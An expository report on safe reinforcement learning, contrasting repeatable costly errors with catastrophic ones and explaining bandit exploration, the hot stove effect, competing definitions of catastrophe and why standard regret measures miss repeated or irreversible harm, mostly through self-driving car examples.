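# Costly and catastrophic errors: why learning agents may repeat some mistakes and must never repeat others

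## Two kinds of mistake and the terms needed to describe them

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts over time towards whatever behaviour scores best. Mistakes are unavoidable because the learner finds out that an action is poor mostly by taking it. Most mistakes waste a little time or cause slight discomfort, and better performance later makes up for them. A few, such as a crash that kills someone, do harm that no later success can repair. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to let a learner keep making the minor mistakes while preventing it from making, or at least from repeating, the irreparable ones.

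Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, drew the line with an autonomous car that is still learning to drive well, where "well" means some mix of travel time, fuel use, passenger comfort and safety. They would tolerate, and even expect, a car that tries poor rates of acceleration, poor cruising speeds and poor positions in the lane over and over, because that is how it arrives at good ones. A rear-end collision is another matter. If the car ever drives into the vehicle ahead, they want that mistake never to recur, ideally in that car or in any other. They add that a fleet has an advantage over human drivers here. The first time a dog jumps into the road, one car may react badly, but if every car then avoids the same mistake, the fleet only ever gets safer. (That holds as long as avoiding one mistake does not push the cars into a new one.)

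*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) also illustrates the distinction with driving. A car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even at the very start of training. The paper leaves the definition of a catastrophic action to a human overseer, who decides what is unacceptable under any circumstances.

### "Never twice" and "never once"

Shperberg and colleagues allow each catastrophe to happen once, while Saunders and colleagues aim for an agent that learns a real-world task "without a single catastrophe".

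The gap between "never twice" and "never once" can be large. Suppose a car can cause a serious crash in fifty different ways. A fleet whose cars share everything they learn could have fifty such crashes and still satisfy "never twice". If each of a thousand cars learned only from its own crashes, the fleet could have fifty thousand. "Never once" allows no crashes in either case.

The standards also require different sources of knowledge. A learner can meet "never twice" by remembering its own accidents, provided it can tell what caused them. To meet "never once", it needs knowledge from another source. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. In their experiments, a person watched the agent and blocked dangerous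 moves. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learners, with the same goal of avoiding the first accident, as in a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Shperberg and colleagues write that designers who can identify a catastrophic action in advance should remove it from the agent's options. The weaker standard, "never twice", is for catastrophic actions that nobody foresaw.

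The definition of "the same mistake" also matters. On a real road, a car almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so banning only exact repeats would prevent very little. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-Based Shield*, therefore widened the aim to cover any similar mistake that leads to the same unsafe outcome. Two rear-end collisions on different streets and at different speeds can then count as the same mistake.

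In this report, a *suboptimal action* is any action that does worse than the best one available. A *costly error* is a mistake whose loss the agent can make up by performing well later, such as a wrong turn that adds twenty minutes to a delivery. A *catastrophe* is an outcome whose harm the agent cannot make up, however well it performs later, and a *catastrophic action* is one that causes a catastrophe in the situation where the agent takes it. The situation matters because driving at 50 km/h is fine on an empty road but catastrophic ten metres behind a stopped lorry. Researchers draw the line between costly errors and catastrophes in different places. A slow collision that only dents a bumper would be a costly error by the definition above, but Shperberg and colleagues list rear-end collisions as catastrophic without mentioning speed.

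### The learning car in the language of reinforcement learning

An experiment with a real car illustrates the remaining terms. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a two-seat electric Renault to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road, with a safety driver on board.

The *agent* is the program that drives. The *state* is the situation in which it has to choose, which Kendall and colleagues represented by one camera image and the car's speed and steering angle. An *action* is what the agent can do in that state, here setting a steering angle and a target speed. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after acting. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward and ended a run when the safety driver took over, so a high total meant a long distance without intervention. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action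 in each state, here a small neural network that training adjusts.

*Exploration* means taking actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. Kendall and colleagues explored by adding random noise to the steering and speed commands. They had to tune the noise carefully, because stronger noise exposed the car to more kinds of situations but made its behavior harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

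An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and a *reset* returns the agent to a starting state so that nothing it did has lasting effects. Here an episode ended when the driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then steered back to the centre of the lane, which took about ten seconds, and the next episode began. With random actions, the driver had to take over roughly every seven metres. After 11 training episodes and about 15 minutes, the best version of the system drove the whole route without an intervention. Drifting out of the lane was thus a costly error, which the car could repeat because a person caught it each time. Without the driver, some of these drifts might have ended in a ditch.

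Researchers usually train learning agents mostly or entirely in simulation, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One reason is that a simulator can be reset completely with almost no effort. Another is that it allows a great deal of practice. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave one of their two simulated drivers the equivalent of 630 years on the road. A public street has no full reset. "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh", said Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). After a crash, someone can tow the car back to its lane, but that doesn't undo the injuries to the people it hit.

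Commercial robotaxis, unlike the learning car in the example, do not have to experiment in traffic with passengers aboard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning inside a simulator. Waymo also uses instances of poor driving on real roads to train a later version, which it tests before release.

A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces into one mathematical model. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Often the agent cannot observe the whole state (a camera cannot show a dog behind a parked van, for example), and the model is then called a *partially observable* Markov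 decision process. Shperberg and colleagues label every state-action pair in this version as safe or catastrophic. The agent does not know the labels beforehand.

*Regret* measures how much reward an agent loses while learning to behave well. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the difference between the expected reward of the agent's policy and that of a reference policy, usually the best one. If the best policy earns 10 points per trip and the car's current policy earns 7, that trip adds 3 points of regret. Over many trips, the regret is the sum of these shortfalls.

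### Why the usual measures leave out repeated accidents

In *Learning a Shield*, Shperberg and colleagues criticize three measures that researchers use to judge learning, because none of them shows whether a catastrophe happened again. The first is whether the agent's policy eventually becomes optimal. The second is how many suboptimal actions the agent takes while it learns, for which they cite Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-MAX* (2002), a paper about an algorithm that reaches near-optimal average reward in limited time. The third is regret, which compares the agent's total reward with that of the best policy.

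Eventual optimality requires only that the learner end up acting optimally, so it allows any number of crashes along the way. A count of suboptimal actions weights harsh braking and a pile-up equally. Total reward gives the pile-up more weight, but good driving elsewhere can offset the loss.

In a simplified hypothetical example, two cars each make 100 trips. Each trip is a single choice with a deterministic result, and the best choice earns 10 points. All the bad trips are among the first 50, so both cars end up following the best policy.

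| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Best trips, 10 points each | 89 | 89 |
| Slow trips | 10, at 2 points each | 8, at 5 points each |
| Trips with a rear-end collision, −10 points each | 1 | 3 |
| Suboptimal trips | 11 | 11 |
| Total reward | 900 | 900 |
| Regret | 100 | 100 |

The cars tie on all three measures, but Car A had one rear-end collision and Car B had three. Car A meets "never twice" but fails "never once", and Car B fails both. A heavier penalty for collisions would separate these two cars, but some other pair of records would then tie.

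Working reward functions have the same structure. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, an agent earns 0.25 for reaching each waypoint, a marker along its route, and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle. Here v is its speed in metres per second, and C is a weight between 0 and 1, drawn at random so that the simulated streets have both careful and careless drivers. An agent with C at 0.4 loses 0.8 for a collision at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). This is slightly more than it earns from three waypoints, or from about sixteen seconds of driving at the speed limit, and it then carries on. If C is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the agent's run, so it loses any later rewards. Trading crashes against waypoints is harmless in simulation, but on a real road the same reward function would make a collision equivalent to a delay.

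Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) raised a similar objection in reinforcement learning theory. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, they noted that a limit on regret does not separate a few severe mistakes from many small ones. If an algorithm chooses drug treatments, for example, doctors would want to tell rare, severe complications from frequent, minor side effects. Dann et al. showed that even an algorithm with the best possible regret guarantee could go on giving the worst treatment to infinitely many patients, because the guarantee lets total regret keep growing, typically with the square root of the number of episodes. The worst treatments can stay within that limit by becoming rarer, without ever stopping. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object to an assumption behind most such guarantees, that the learner can recover from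 every mistake.

Dann and colleagues proposed a stricter guarantee. It limits the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than a given threshold, and it does so for every threshold at once. This guarantee distinguishes the two cars. At a threshold of 15 points, Car A has one bad trip and Car B has three, because a trip with a collision scores 20 points below the best trip and a slow trip scores at most 8 below. But their definition uses the expected shortfall, so a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand and otherwise drives perfectly falls short by only 0.02 points per trip and would pass under most thresholds.

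Counting collisions by severity doesn't show repetition either. Suppose a Car C matches Car B on every total and on every count, at every threshold, but its three collisions were all different: it ran into the vehicle ahead, then hit a dog, then slid on ice into a parked van. To see that Car C, unlike Car B, never repeated a catastrophe, someone has to record which mistake led to each collision. Shperberg and colleagues therefore make the requirement a constraint separate from the reward. Their agents must earn as much reward as they can without executing any catastrophic action more than once.

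## Why a learner has to repeat suboptimal actions

A learner that is banned from repeating catastrophes can still repeat its other mistakes, and it needs to, because outcomes on a road are noisy. A poor manoeuvre sometimes turns out better than a good one, so the learner has to try both many times before it can tell which is better.

Suppose a learning car has two ways of joining a busy road. If it merges early, it gets into the first gap it aims for 60% of the time. If it merges late, it succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, it has to wait a few seconds for another gap. The car has not been given either percentage, and it will merge 10,000 times. If it always merged early, it would succeed about 6,000 times, compared with about 5,000 if it always merged late.

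Statisticians call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after an imagined slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a worthier setting, where several treatments of unknown efficacy are available for a long sequence of patients. In both settings, the learner sees only the result of the action it took, not what another action would have produced.

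### What one failure shows

Even if the car knew the two failure rates and only had to find out which belonged to which manoeuvre, it would learn very little from a single failure. Late merges fail 50% of the time and early merges 40%. If the car picks a manoeuvre at random and fails, the chance that it picked the worse one rises from 50% to 50/90, or about 56%. Ten tries of each aren't enough to be sure either, because late merging will do at least as well as early merging about 41% of the time. With a hundred tries of each, that chance is still about 9%.

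Suppose instead that a car starts by merging early and never does so again after its first failure. With a failure rate of 40%, it merges early 1/0.4 = 2.5 times on average. It then merges late for the rest of the 10,000 rounds, which loses an average of 0.1 successes per round. The total loss is about 1,000 successes, almost as many as if it had always merged late.

A *greedy* learner tries each action once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. Kaufmann's lecture slides *Multi-Armed Bandits* give a minimum for its loss, based on one unlucky start. If the first early merge fails and the first late merge succeeds, the average for early merging is zero and the average for late merging stays above zero, so the car never merges early again. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and loses about 1,000 successes, so the greedy learner loses at least 200 on average.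 Over ten times as many rounds, this minimum would be ten times as large.

Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same odds of 60% and 50%. In each of 50 rounds, a model passed an arithmetic question to one of two helpers and could see how often each had been right. The prompt included a reminder that a helper with few attempts might deserve another try. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. GPT-5, the newest model in the experiment (2025), explored somewhat more than the other two.

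Dropping an action early does little harm if there are many good replacements. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) covers problems with so many near-optimal actions that a learner that discards one after poor results will probably find another about as good. But a car with only two ways of merging could be left with the worse one if it dropped the other early.

### How much repetition is unavoidable

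Lai and Robbins worked out how often a good learner has to take a worse action. By "good" they meant, roughly, that the learner's regret grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of rounds, whatever the success rates are. This condition rules out a car programmed always to merge early. It has no regret in this example, but it would add regret in every round if late merging were better.

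Over T rounds, a good learner must take the worse action at least about

ln T / KL

times on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how quickly the results of the worse action show that it is not as good as the best one. Each failed late merge makes a true success rate of 50% more likely relative to 60%, by a factor of 0.5/0.4. Each successful one makes it less likely, by a factor of 0.5/0.6. Late merges fail and succeed equally often, so the average of the logarithms is

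KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.0204.

The number 0.0204 is small because one late merge provides little evidence. With T at 10,000, ln T is about 9.21, so the car has to merge late about 450 times (9.21 / 0.0204). It loses 0.1 successes each time, or about 45 in total. The car that gave up on early merging after one failure lost more than twenty times as much.

A rough argument explains the formula. After n late merges, the chance that an action with a 60% success rate would have produced such a poor record is about e^(−n × KL). If the car wrongly dismissed a better action, it would lose something in every remaining round, so it has to keep trying late merging until this chance falls to about 1 in T. After 450 late merges, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

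The bound is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as the number of rounds grows. So at 10,000 rounds, 450 indicates the scale of the repetition but is not a strict minimum.

The number of repeats depends heavily on the gap between the actions. Inequalities in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) imply that the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of a small gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many tries. A manoeuvre that succeeded only 10% of the time would be much easier to dismiss, taking about 17 tries by the same formula.

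### Upper confidence bounds

Lai and Robbins also introduced a way to keep repetition near this minimum, the *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple version called UCB1. It works as follows:

1. Take each action once.
2. Before every later round, give each action a score: its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n). Here t is the number of rounds so far, and n is the number of times the learner has taken that action.
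3. Take the action with the highest score, update its average, and return to step 2.

The bonus reflects uncertainty, so it is large for an action with few tries and shrinks as the learner tries that action more. The score is a high but still plausible estimate of the action's true success rate.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the car has merged early 750 times with 450 successes, and late 250 times with 125 successes. Early merging scores 0.600 + 0.136 = 0.736 and late merging scores 0.500 + 0.235 = 0.735, so the car merges early. If early merging keeps succeeding 60% of the time, its bonus shrinks a little with each try, and within about ten rounds late merging has the higher score and the car merges late again.

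These turns become rarer. The table shows how often the car would merge late under UCB1 if both averages always equalled the true success rates. Real averages fluctuate, so actual counts would vary.

| Rounds so far | Late merges so far | Share of late merges since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 880 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 1,730 | 1% |

Each late merge reduces the bonus for late merging. While the car merges early, that bonus recovers only through ln t, which rises ever more slowly. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a learner returns to old actions less and less often because the logarithm flattens. But the logarithm never stops rising, so the learner always eventually retries an action that did badly at first by chance.

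In this simplified calculation, the car loses about 88 successes over 10,000 rounds, roughly twice the 45 from Lai and Robbins' formula. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of times UCB1 takes a worse action is at most 8 ln T divided by the square of the gap, plus a small constant. Their guarantee holds after any number of rounds, but it is loose, allowing the merging car about 7,400 late merges in 10,000 rounds. Like Lai and Robbins' bound, it grows logarithmically, so going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the limit on late merges by only half.

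A learner that explores at a fixed rate does worse in the long run. If the car chose at random in 10% of rounds, it would merge late at least 500 times in 10,000 rounds and 50,000 times in a million. Auer and colleagues showed that reducing the exploration rate in proportion to 1/t can restore logarithmic growth, but the designer then has to know something about the size of the gap.

UCB also helped a language model that had trouble exploring by itself. Choi and colleagues ran another test with Qwen2.5-7B, in which one helper was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without support, the model ended half of its runs mostly using the worse helper. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut that share to 23%, and supplying the calculated scores cut it to zero.

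Training can produce good average performance without fixing the problem. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on bandit problems until they performed about as well as UCB on average. But the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to give up on the best action early. Average regret hid these failures, much as it hides repeated accidents.

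### The hot stove effect

Learners that avoid whatever once went badly also develop a systematic bias, which Denrell and March (2001) called the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one (retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*).

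The bias arises because a learner keeps taking actions it overestimates, and so discovers the error, but avoids actions it underestimates and never collects the results that would correct the estimate. The bias is strongest against risky actions, because they produce very bad results more often than steady actions with the same average. It also affects unfamiliar actions, which often go badly until the learner has had some practice.

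Suppose a car can use a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a motorway, which takes 15 minutes on nine days out of ten and 40 minutes on the tenth. The motorway averages 17.5 minutes. A car that abandons the motorway after its first jam will do so after ten trips on average, and will then lose an average of 2.5 minutes on every later trip.

The bias can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid an action completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) calculated the bias for a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive but only once more if it is negative. When payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. The bias disappears with enough samples, but it can be substantial before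 then.

In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), Haupt and Narayanan found the same bias in ε-greedy, a standard learning algorithm that usually takes the action with the best average payoff and occasionally picks one at random. When it chooses between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1, its probability of choosing the certain payoff approaches 100%, as long as its random exploration fades at a suitable rate. Nobody programmed in this preference, and adding a bonus like the one in UCB removed it.

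A learner can reduce the bias by adapting more slowly, which gives risky and new options a fairer trial, but Denrell and March point out that this also makes it more likely to persist with options that really are poor. Better feedback can also help. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists information about the option not taken among the factors that affect how likely the effect is. For example, a traffic report could show the car that the motorway is usually clear.

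### How far a ban on repetition can reach

Permanently banning an action after one bad result deliberately builds the hot stove effect into a learner. For early merging, a ban would give up about 1,000 successes to avoid failures that each lose only a few seconds. The trade-off changes if failure means a head-on collision. A learner that relied on statistics alone would try a manoeuvre with a 90% failure rate about 17 times before largely giving it up, and about 15 of those tries would fail. The information is worth 15 missed gaps but not 15 head-on collisions, and the car loses very little by never trying that manoeuvre again.

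The ban should therefore cover only the small class of catastrophic errors, and it should apply only to the action that caused the harm. If another driver runs a red light and hits the car, forbidding the car to cross on green removes a good action without preventing any harm. If every takeover by the safety driver in Kendall and colleagues' experiment had led to a permanent ban on the last steering command, the car would soon have had few commands left, and an agent under too many prohibitions may stop moving.

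The case for repetition also depends on each trial's loss being bounded and not affecting the next trial. Auer and colleagues require rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and each action's expected reward to stay the same regardless of what happened before. A missed gap meets both conditions, because the learner loses at most one success and the next merge starts afresh.

Clinical trials satisfy the conditions only from the doctors' point of view. A patient who dies cannot try the other treatment, but the next patient's chances are the same as before, so the mathematics still holds. If two treatments have cure rates of 60% and 50%, a good learner treating 10,000 patients would give about 450 of them the worse treatment, and about 45 more patients would go uncured than if everyone had received the better one. Unlike the doctors, a car that wrecks itself while merging gets no further trials.

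## What makes an error catastrophic

Researchers have defined catastrophe in several ways. Three events show how the definitions differ: a scratched bumper, a written-off car and a dead pedestrian. If a self-driving car is written off, its owner may have another one on the same route the next day. If the car kills a pedestrian and is only dented, it can go on driving and learning, but the death is irreversible. Some definitions count only one of these two accidents as catastrophic.

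### Five definitions

Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for irreparable harm of any size. Their examples include serious medical errors, discriminatory sentencing and the crash of a robotic vehicle. By this definition, a crash that kills someone is catastrophic, while one that only scratches a bumper is not. A written-off car falls in between, because the car is lost but the owner can buy another.

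Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, asked instead whether the agent can get back to where it started. They call an environment *ergodic* if the agent can reach every state from every other state, or, informally, "if any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A robot helicopter that is learning to fly does not live in such an environment, since it cannot recover by itself from a crash. Bad luck can wreck almost any machine, so Moldovan and Abbeel do not demand certainty. They call a policy safe at level δ if

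P(the agent gets from s_T back to s_0) ≥ δ,

where s_0 is the home state and s_T is wherever the agent happens to be when someone recalls it. The agent must also know how to get back. If there are two possible roads home and it cannot tell which one is open, it is not safe merely because one of them is.

One test counts an error as catastrophic if the agent cannot return to an earlier state afterwards. A written-off car fails this test because it cannot drive home, as a car with a scratched bumper still can. A car that has killed a pedestrian can usually drive home too, so the test does not count the death as catastrophic unless the designer made the pedestrian's life part of the state. But a designer can also include too much in the state. If it includes the paintwork, every scratch counts as catastrophic, because a car cannot repaint itself.

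Getting home also doesn't necessarily repair the harm an agent has done. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines recovery, for AI agents that operate computers, as reaching a state in which the agent has repaired or reduced the harm as far as possible. Under this definition, a car that has hit someone would have to stop and call an ambulance. The definition better describes what to do after an accident, but it does not separate catastrophes from other harm, because an agent can meet it even when none of the harm can be repaired or reduced.

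Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to let a learner control gas turbines without damaging them. They call a step from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward is below a fixed threshold. A series of small losses is never fatal, however large the total. If the threshold is −1 and the rewards are −0.5 for the scratch, −50 for the write-off and −1,000 for the death, the last two are fatal. But the designer has to choose those numbers. Kendall and colleagues rewarded their car for forward speed, and a reward of that kind includes no penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

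Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, define *avoidable catastrophes* as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy would visit rarely or never. All three events fit, since a very good driver rarely scratches a bumper either. The definition depends on how often a good policy reaches a state, not on how bad the state is. In their experiments, they counted every life lost in several Atari games as a catastrophe, although they describe such losses as inconsequential.

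Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as anything a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Depending on the overseer, this definition can fit any of the three events or none of them. In their experiments with the video game Pong, for example, they treated moving the agent's paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, although it does no harm in the ordinary game.

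| Definition of a catastrophe | Scratched bumper | Written-off car | Dead pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreparable harm (Plaut and colleagues) | No | Yes, unless a replacement makes up for it | Yes |
| The agent cannot return home (Moldovan and Abbeel) | No, unless the state includes the paintwork | Yes | No, unless the state includes the pedestrian |
| The reward for one step is below a threshold (Hans and colleagues) | Depends on the reward | Depends on the reward | Depends on the reward |
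| A good policy rarely or never goes there (Lipton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unacceptable to the overseer (Saunders and colleagues) | Probably not | Probably | Almost certainly |

### Whose loss counts

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from counting losses to different people or to the machine. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that makes the difference easy to calculate. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A detour takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip (0.99 × 90) and the detour 80.

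An owner with an endless supply of free robots should send them on the direct route through the crowd. An owner with only one robot should expect it to make 99 deliveries on that route, worth 8,910 points, before someone destroys it. A robot that takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip, and the direct route has the higher expected total only for jobs of up to 22 trips. If the owner could buy new robots for 910 points each, the two routes would be equally good. A destroyed robot can earn nothing more, but for an owner who can replace it cheaply, the loss is a costly error rather than a catastrophic one.

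The same applies to a written-off car in a large fleet, but the size of the fleet makes no difference to the pedestrian. According to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, trial and error "may result in damage to the learning system (or any other system)". The definition based on returning home leaves out damage to other systems. This omission matters most on a road, where the people who bear the worst losses usually neither own the car nor choose its reward.

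### When the mistake happens

The step that does the damage often comes after the mistake. Hans and colleagues call a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal step from then on. A car doing 50 km/h ten metres behind a stopped lorry, with no room to swerve, is in such a state, because even with hard braking (8 metres per second squared) it needs about twelve metres to stop. The car hasn't hit the lorry yet, and a reward based on speed or comfort would still look normal.

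Their simulated turbine works the same way. The controller sets a fuel level between 0 and 1 and can change it by only 0.05 per step. More fuel brings more reward but also more humming, a vibration that is multiplied at each step by twice the new fuel level. Suppose fuel is at 0.9 and humming at 3. The reward on arriving in this state is 2.9. If the controller now cuts fuel as fast as it can, the next three rewards are 1.9, 0.0 and −3.6, and the last is well below the threshold of −1. Every other choice produces more humming. The mistake came before this state. One step earlier, humming must have been about 1.7 and fuel at least 0.85. Even from 0.85, cutting fuel at every step leads to a reward of about −1.5 on the fifth step. The turbine was therefore already in a supercritical state, although its reward was still about 2.8 or more.

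Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can still avert it just before it happens. They used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so that the overseer would not need any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

Small risks are also hard to classify. Hans and colleagues call an action fatal if it has any chance of leading to a fatal step. By this definition, every action on a public road is fatal, including staying parked. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ allows some risk, but it may then be impossible to identify a single unsafe action. If a route has a 1% chance of wrecking the car and δ is 0.9, a policy of driving it ten times is safe (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) and a policy of driving it eleven times is not (0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895), although the eleventh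 trip is no more dangerous than the first. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that only policies, not single states or actions, can be safe or unsafe. Shperberg and colleagues instead label each state-action pair as safe or catastrophic. This works well for a single dangerous action, such as driving into the back of a lorry, but poorly for risks that become serious only through repetition.

### Adding rewards and multiplying chances of survival

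Adding up rewards works for costly errors, because a gain on one trip can offset a loss on another. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that most theory ensures losses can be offset by assuming that rewards are bounded. If the designer scores a pedestrian's death at −1,000,000 points and a good trip at 10, then 100,000 good trips cancel the death, and it counts as a costly error rather than a catastrophic one.

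Liaw and Plaut describe two ways to represent an error that nothing can cancel. One is a state with poor rewards that the agent can never leave. The other, which they use, is to let losses be arbitrarily large. They prove that an algorithm that always acts in the first round, instead of holding back when a situation looks unfamiliar, can then have infinite expected regret from that one round. Many bandit algorithms, including UCB1, start in just this way. (Whether a death should have a price at all is a separate question.)

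Some losses lie between the two kinds, because they reduce what the agent can earn later. In a coin game that Baumann and colleagues discuss, an agent stakes all its money in every round and either gains 50% or loses 40%, with equal probability. The average over all outcomes grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss leave the agent with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, so a typical agent loses about 5% a round and eventually has almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained on this game with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm finished with less than they started with.

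Plaut and colleagues removed ordinary reward from the problem and kept only survival. In their model, the payoff in each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is then the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where μ₁ is the payoff in the first step, and so on. Suppose Car D makes 99 trips without any risk and one that is certain to end in a fatal crash, while Car E runs a 1% risk on each of 100 trips. The payoffs add up to 99 for both cars. Their products are 0 for Car D and about 0.37 for Car E.

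### Sublinear and subconstant regret

A learner can improve steadily by the usual measure while its chance of survival approaches zero. Suppose a car makes √T errors in T steps, each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other steps carry no risk.

| Steps | Errors | Error rate | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00004 |

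The error rate falls tenfold between the second row and the third, but the car's chance of survival drops from fair to almost zero. If each error instead meant losing one point, the same record would count as successful learning, because the average loss per step approaches zero.

Regret that behaves like this is *sublinear*. It may grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps T, so regret divided by T approaches 0. *Subconstant* regret is much stricter, since the total must approach 0 as T grows. Plaut and colleagues measure regret as a mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. With a mentor that never errs, the car's regret is 0.63 after 10,000 steps and 0.99996 after a million. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so this regret is sublinear even for a car that is certain to crash, and only the subconstant requirement excludes such a car.

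Logarithmic regret, which is about the best a learner can do in an ordinary bandit problem, is not enough either. The car choosing between early and late merges needed about 450 late merges in 10,000 rounds. If each had carried a 1% risk of a fatal crash, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1%.

A learner can achieve subconstant regret while still making errors, by making each one less dangerous. If the car still makes √T errors but limits the risk of each to 1/T, the risks add up to at most 0.01 over 10,000 steps and 0.001 over a million. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues reduces the danger of each error by asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Its guarantee is worthless if the mentor is itself likely to cause a catastrophe, since matching such a mentor is easy.

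Whether payoffs are added or multiplied matters less when total regret must approach zero. The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so a car whose risks add up to 0.01 survives with a probability of at least 0.99. Plaut and colleagues prove the same subconstant bound for sums of payoffs as for products. Ordinary regret is therefore unsuitable less because it adds payoffs than because it allows the total to keep growing and uses rewards that let gains cancel harm.

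*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a further flaw in some definitions of regret, which compare the agent with a better policy only in the states that the agent itself reaches. Suppose a car wrecks itself on the first of 10,000 trips. No policy could earn anything with the wrecked car, so the agent's regret stops growing for the remaining 9,999 trips. The paper instead compares the agent with a mentor that starts in the same place and makes its own choices from there. If the mentor earns 10 points a trip, the wreck adds almost 100,000 points of regret.

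With this comparison, even sublinear regret rules out a fixed chance of an early wreck, because the expected loss would grow in proportion to the number of trips. But a wreck on one of the last trips adds little regret, because there is hardly any reward left to lose. A pedestrian's death isn't counted at all if the car can keep earning reward afterwards.

### Christiano's two problems

In his post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He measures a learner's probability of catastrophic failure separately from its total reward if no such failure occurs. He compares the learner with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

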